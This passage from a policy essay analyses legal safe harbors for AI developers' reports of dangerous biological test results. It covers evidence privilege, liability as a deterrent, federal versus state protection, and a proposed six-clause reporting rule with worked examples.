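Lawmakers can address part of this problem by protecting only the information that the reporting duty created, as Congress did for road safety. To receive certain federal repair money, states had to survey their dangerous intersections, and they worried that crash victims would use the surveys against them. Congress therefore barred courts from admitting the surveys or ordering anyone to produce them. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a man whose wife had died at an intersection in Washington State sought the county's accident records. The Supreme Court upheld the protection but read it narrowly. Accident reports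 that the police had collected for their own purposes remained available from the police, so plaintiffs would be no worse off than if the federal program had never existed.

The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks draws a similar line. Under such a rule, the families would lose the April summary as evidence, but they could often prove the same facts, more slowly and less vividly, from other records and testimony.

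The principle works less well for opinions. If a protected assessment exists, the company's lawyers will tell evaluators to put their frank views only there. The emails that the families might once have obtained would then contain little useful evidence. Questioning helps, but a virologist may not remember eighteen months later how worried she was. The families would therefore lose evidence, though the state would gain an opinion that the virologist might never have written down without the protection.

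An exception for disasters would defeat the purpose of the safe harbor, although it sounds fair because victims most need the evidence after a mass killing. The developer's lawyers are worried about the lawsuit that would follow such an event, so they would draft the summary as if the protection did not exist.

Lawmakers could also reduce the loss by making the developer liable for an attack even without proof of carelessness. The families would still have to show that the model caused the harm, but not what the company knew. American nuclear law similarly requires operators to carry insurance and to give up most of their usual defenses after a sufficiently severe accident. Such a rule for AI would be a much larger change than protecting a filing, and AI companies would certainly resist it.

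### Putting bad facts in a protected filing

A developer might also deliberately use a safe harbor to withhold evidence. It could send the state every alarming message its staff had written, then tell the families that the messages were all protected.

If a safe harbor covers only material created for the report, a company can't shield its original messages by including them in the filing, because they stay on its servers and remain open to discovery. But if nobody may use a lead from the filing, the company can still protect facts by being the first to mention them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the 2015 cyber-sharing law shields companies from suits that arise from the act of sharing. That protection doesn't stop anyone from investigating the underlying attack, and an AI rule should likewise allow officials to follow leads, although developers will then be less candid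 about anything that could start an investigation. NASA's reporting system for pilots instead bars the FAA from using derived information, which is easier to accept when a pilot has drifted off course than when a company has released a dangerous product.

A developer could also try to use a report as legal cover. It could report a serious danger, release the model without adequate filters, and later argue that the government knew. Lawmakers can prevent this by stating that a report is no defense to a claim about the release. Nor should a developer be able to treat the lack of a government response as permission, since an understaffed office may be slow to react. Delo puts the annual budget of the main US federal agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

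### Liability as a deterrent

The strongest argument against a blanket safe harbor is that the prospect of paying damages for an attack gives developers a reason to prevent one. Immunity would remove their fear of putting things in writing, but it would also remove that reason.

Suppose a better filter costs $30 million and would reduce the chance of a biological attack from 2% to 1%. An attack would lead to claims of $5 billion, which victims' families would have an 80% chance of winning. The filter would save the developer an expected $40 million (1% × 80% × $5 billion), so the developer would buy it. With complete immunity, the developer would save nothing and wouldn't buy the filter.

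Now suppose lawmakers protect only the summary. In this invented example, if the families' chance of winning falls from 80% to 70%, the filter still saves the developer $35 million, so the developer still buys it. If the chance falls to 50%, the filter saves only $25 million, which is less than it costs. A narrow evidence rule is therefore quite harmful if plaintiffs usually can't prove their case from other records, but fairly harmless otherwise.

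Blanket immunity would also protect developers that had nothing useful to report, and a government that granted it would give up a fairly dependable deterrent for a policy that might not make developers more candid. Supporters could make a good argument that early warning is worth more than compensation after a pandemic, which no company could fully pay, if immunity reliably produced early warnings. The evidence from other industries doesn't show that it does. Hospitals with legal protection still failed to record most harm, and companies that used the EPA's permanent amnesty mainly disclosed minor violations.

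### Promises that bind state courts

A federal protection can shield a developer in California's courts if it comes from Congress, but not if it comes from an agency or a White House task force. In *Guillen*, the Supreme Court held that Congress had the power to keep road surveys out of state trials, disagreeing with Washington State's highest court. The justices accepted that Congress could reasonably expect the protection to lead to more diligent surveys and so safer roads, though they had no measurements of how much the surveys improved.

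A state can protect a filing only in its own courts. A New York judge hearing a suit by New York victims would not have to follow a California evidence rule, and investors suing under federal securities law could ask for the filing under federal privilege rules. A developer would have to plan for the least protective court it might face. A state safe harbor would still help with the state's own penalties, and it would be much quicker to enact than a federal one.

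### A narrow rule for biological findings

The rule below takes its reporting trigger from the chemical industry, where companies must report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance is dangerous. The rule protects little beyond the report and the opinions written for it.

1. A large developer must report a biological test result within 15 days of the date when it knew, or should have known, that the result reasonably supports the conclusion that a model may give substantial uplift. This applies even if nobody has been hurt and the developer doesn't plan to release the model.
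2. The report must give the results, the participants' training, the size of effect that the test could have missed, and a signed opinion from each evaluator, including those who disagree.
3. In a suit for damages, no court may admit the report or the signed opinions or order anyone to produce them. Test data, messages and other records that the developer would have created anyway are not protected. Lawyers may question evaluators about what they saw and thought at the time.
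4. The state may use the report to require safeguards or delay a release. Except in an emergency, it must give the developer ten working days' notice and treat rival models with the same capability in the same way. It may follow leads, but it may not fine the developer for an honest mistake in the report if the developer corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.
5. A developer that reports late, but before anyone asks, pays a fine for each day of delay and keeps the protection in clause 3.
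6. A developer loses all protection if it knowingly or recklessly leaves out or falsifies a result, destroys test data, or releases the model without the safeguards it described in the report. It must also pay up to 3% of its annual revenue.

Plaintiffs would have a reason to allege concealment, so an allegation alone should not give them access to the report. A judge could require some evidence from another source, such as a test result missing from the developer's list, and then read the report in private before deciding whether to grant access.

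With clause 3 alone, the developer would still choose a report that was true but uninformative. In the earlier calculation, a full report cost the developer $15 million on average, including $10 million from litigation. Removing the litigation cost leaves $5 million for the risk of new restrictions, but the uninformative report cost only $0.6 million, from a 0.1% chance of a $600 million fine. The required contents in clause 2 matter more, because they make a vague report illegal and so raise the chance of a fine. The full report becomes cheaper once that chance exceeds about 0.83% ($5 million divided by $600 million).

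A developer reports in good faith in April that its model makes novices 1.1 times as likely to succeed. In June an analyst finds that a spreadsheet error put several participants in the wrong group and that the correct figure is 1.8. The developer tells the state 12 days later. It pays no fine, even if it was careless with the spreadsheet. The families cannot later use either version, but they can obtain the data and argue that a careful company would have noticed the error sooner. SB 53 is harsher, since its good-faith exception also requires the statement to have been reasonable. The gentler treatment may make some companies less careful, but punishing them for corrections would make them slower to look for mistakes.

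In one example, a company's evaluators finish on 31 March, so its report is due on 15 April. A manager holds the report back during preparations for a launch, and the company files it on 20 June, 66 days late. At $50,000 a day, the fine is $3.3 million. The report is still protected, because a company that lost protection by missing the deadline would have little reason ever to file. The company would have lost the protection if it had waited until a subpoena arrived. A fine of $50,000 a day is probably too small to stop a company earning tens of millions of dollars a day from delaying a report to keep a launch quiet.

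**A concealed result.** The company reports an inconclusive trial with novices but omits a second trial, in which trained biologists did far better with the model. An evaluator who has resigned reports the omission to the Attorney General. Clause 6 applies, so the families can show the jury both the report and the omitted result, and the state can seek the revenue-based fine. Without that evaluator, or an auditor who can compare the report with the company's list of completed tests, the company might keep the result secret and still be protected.

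A company that suspected what the second trial would show, and cancelled it before the biologists started, would have complied with every clause.
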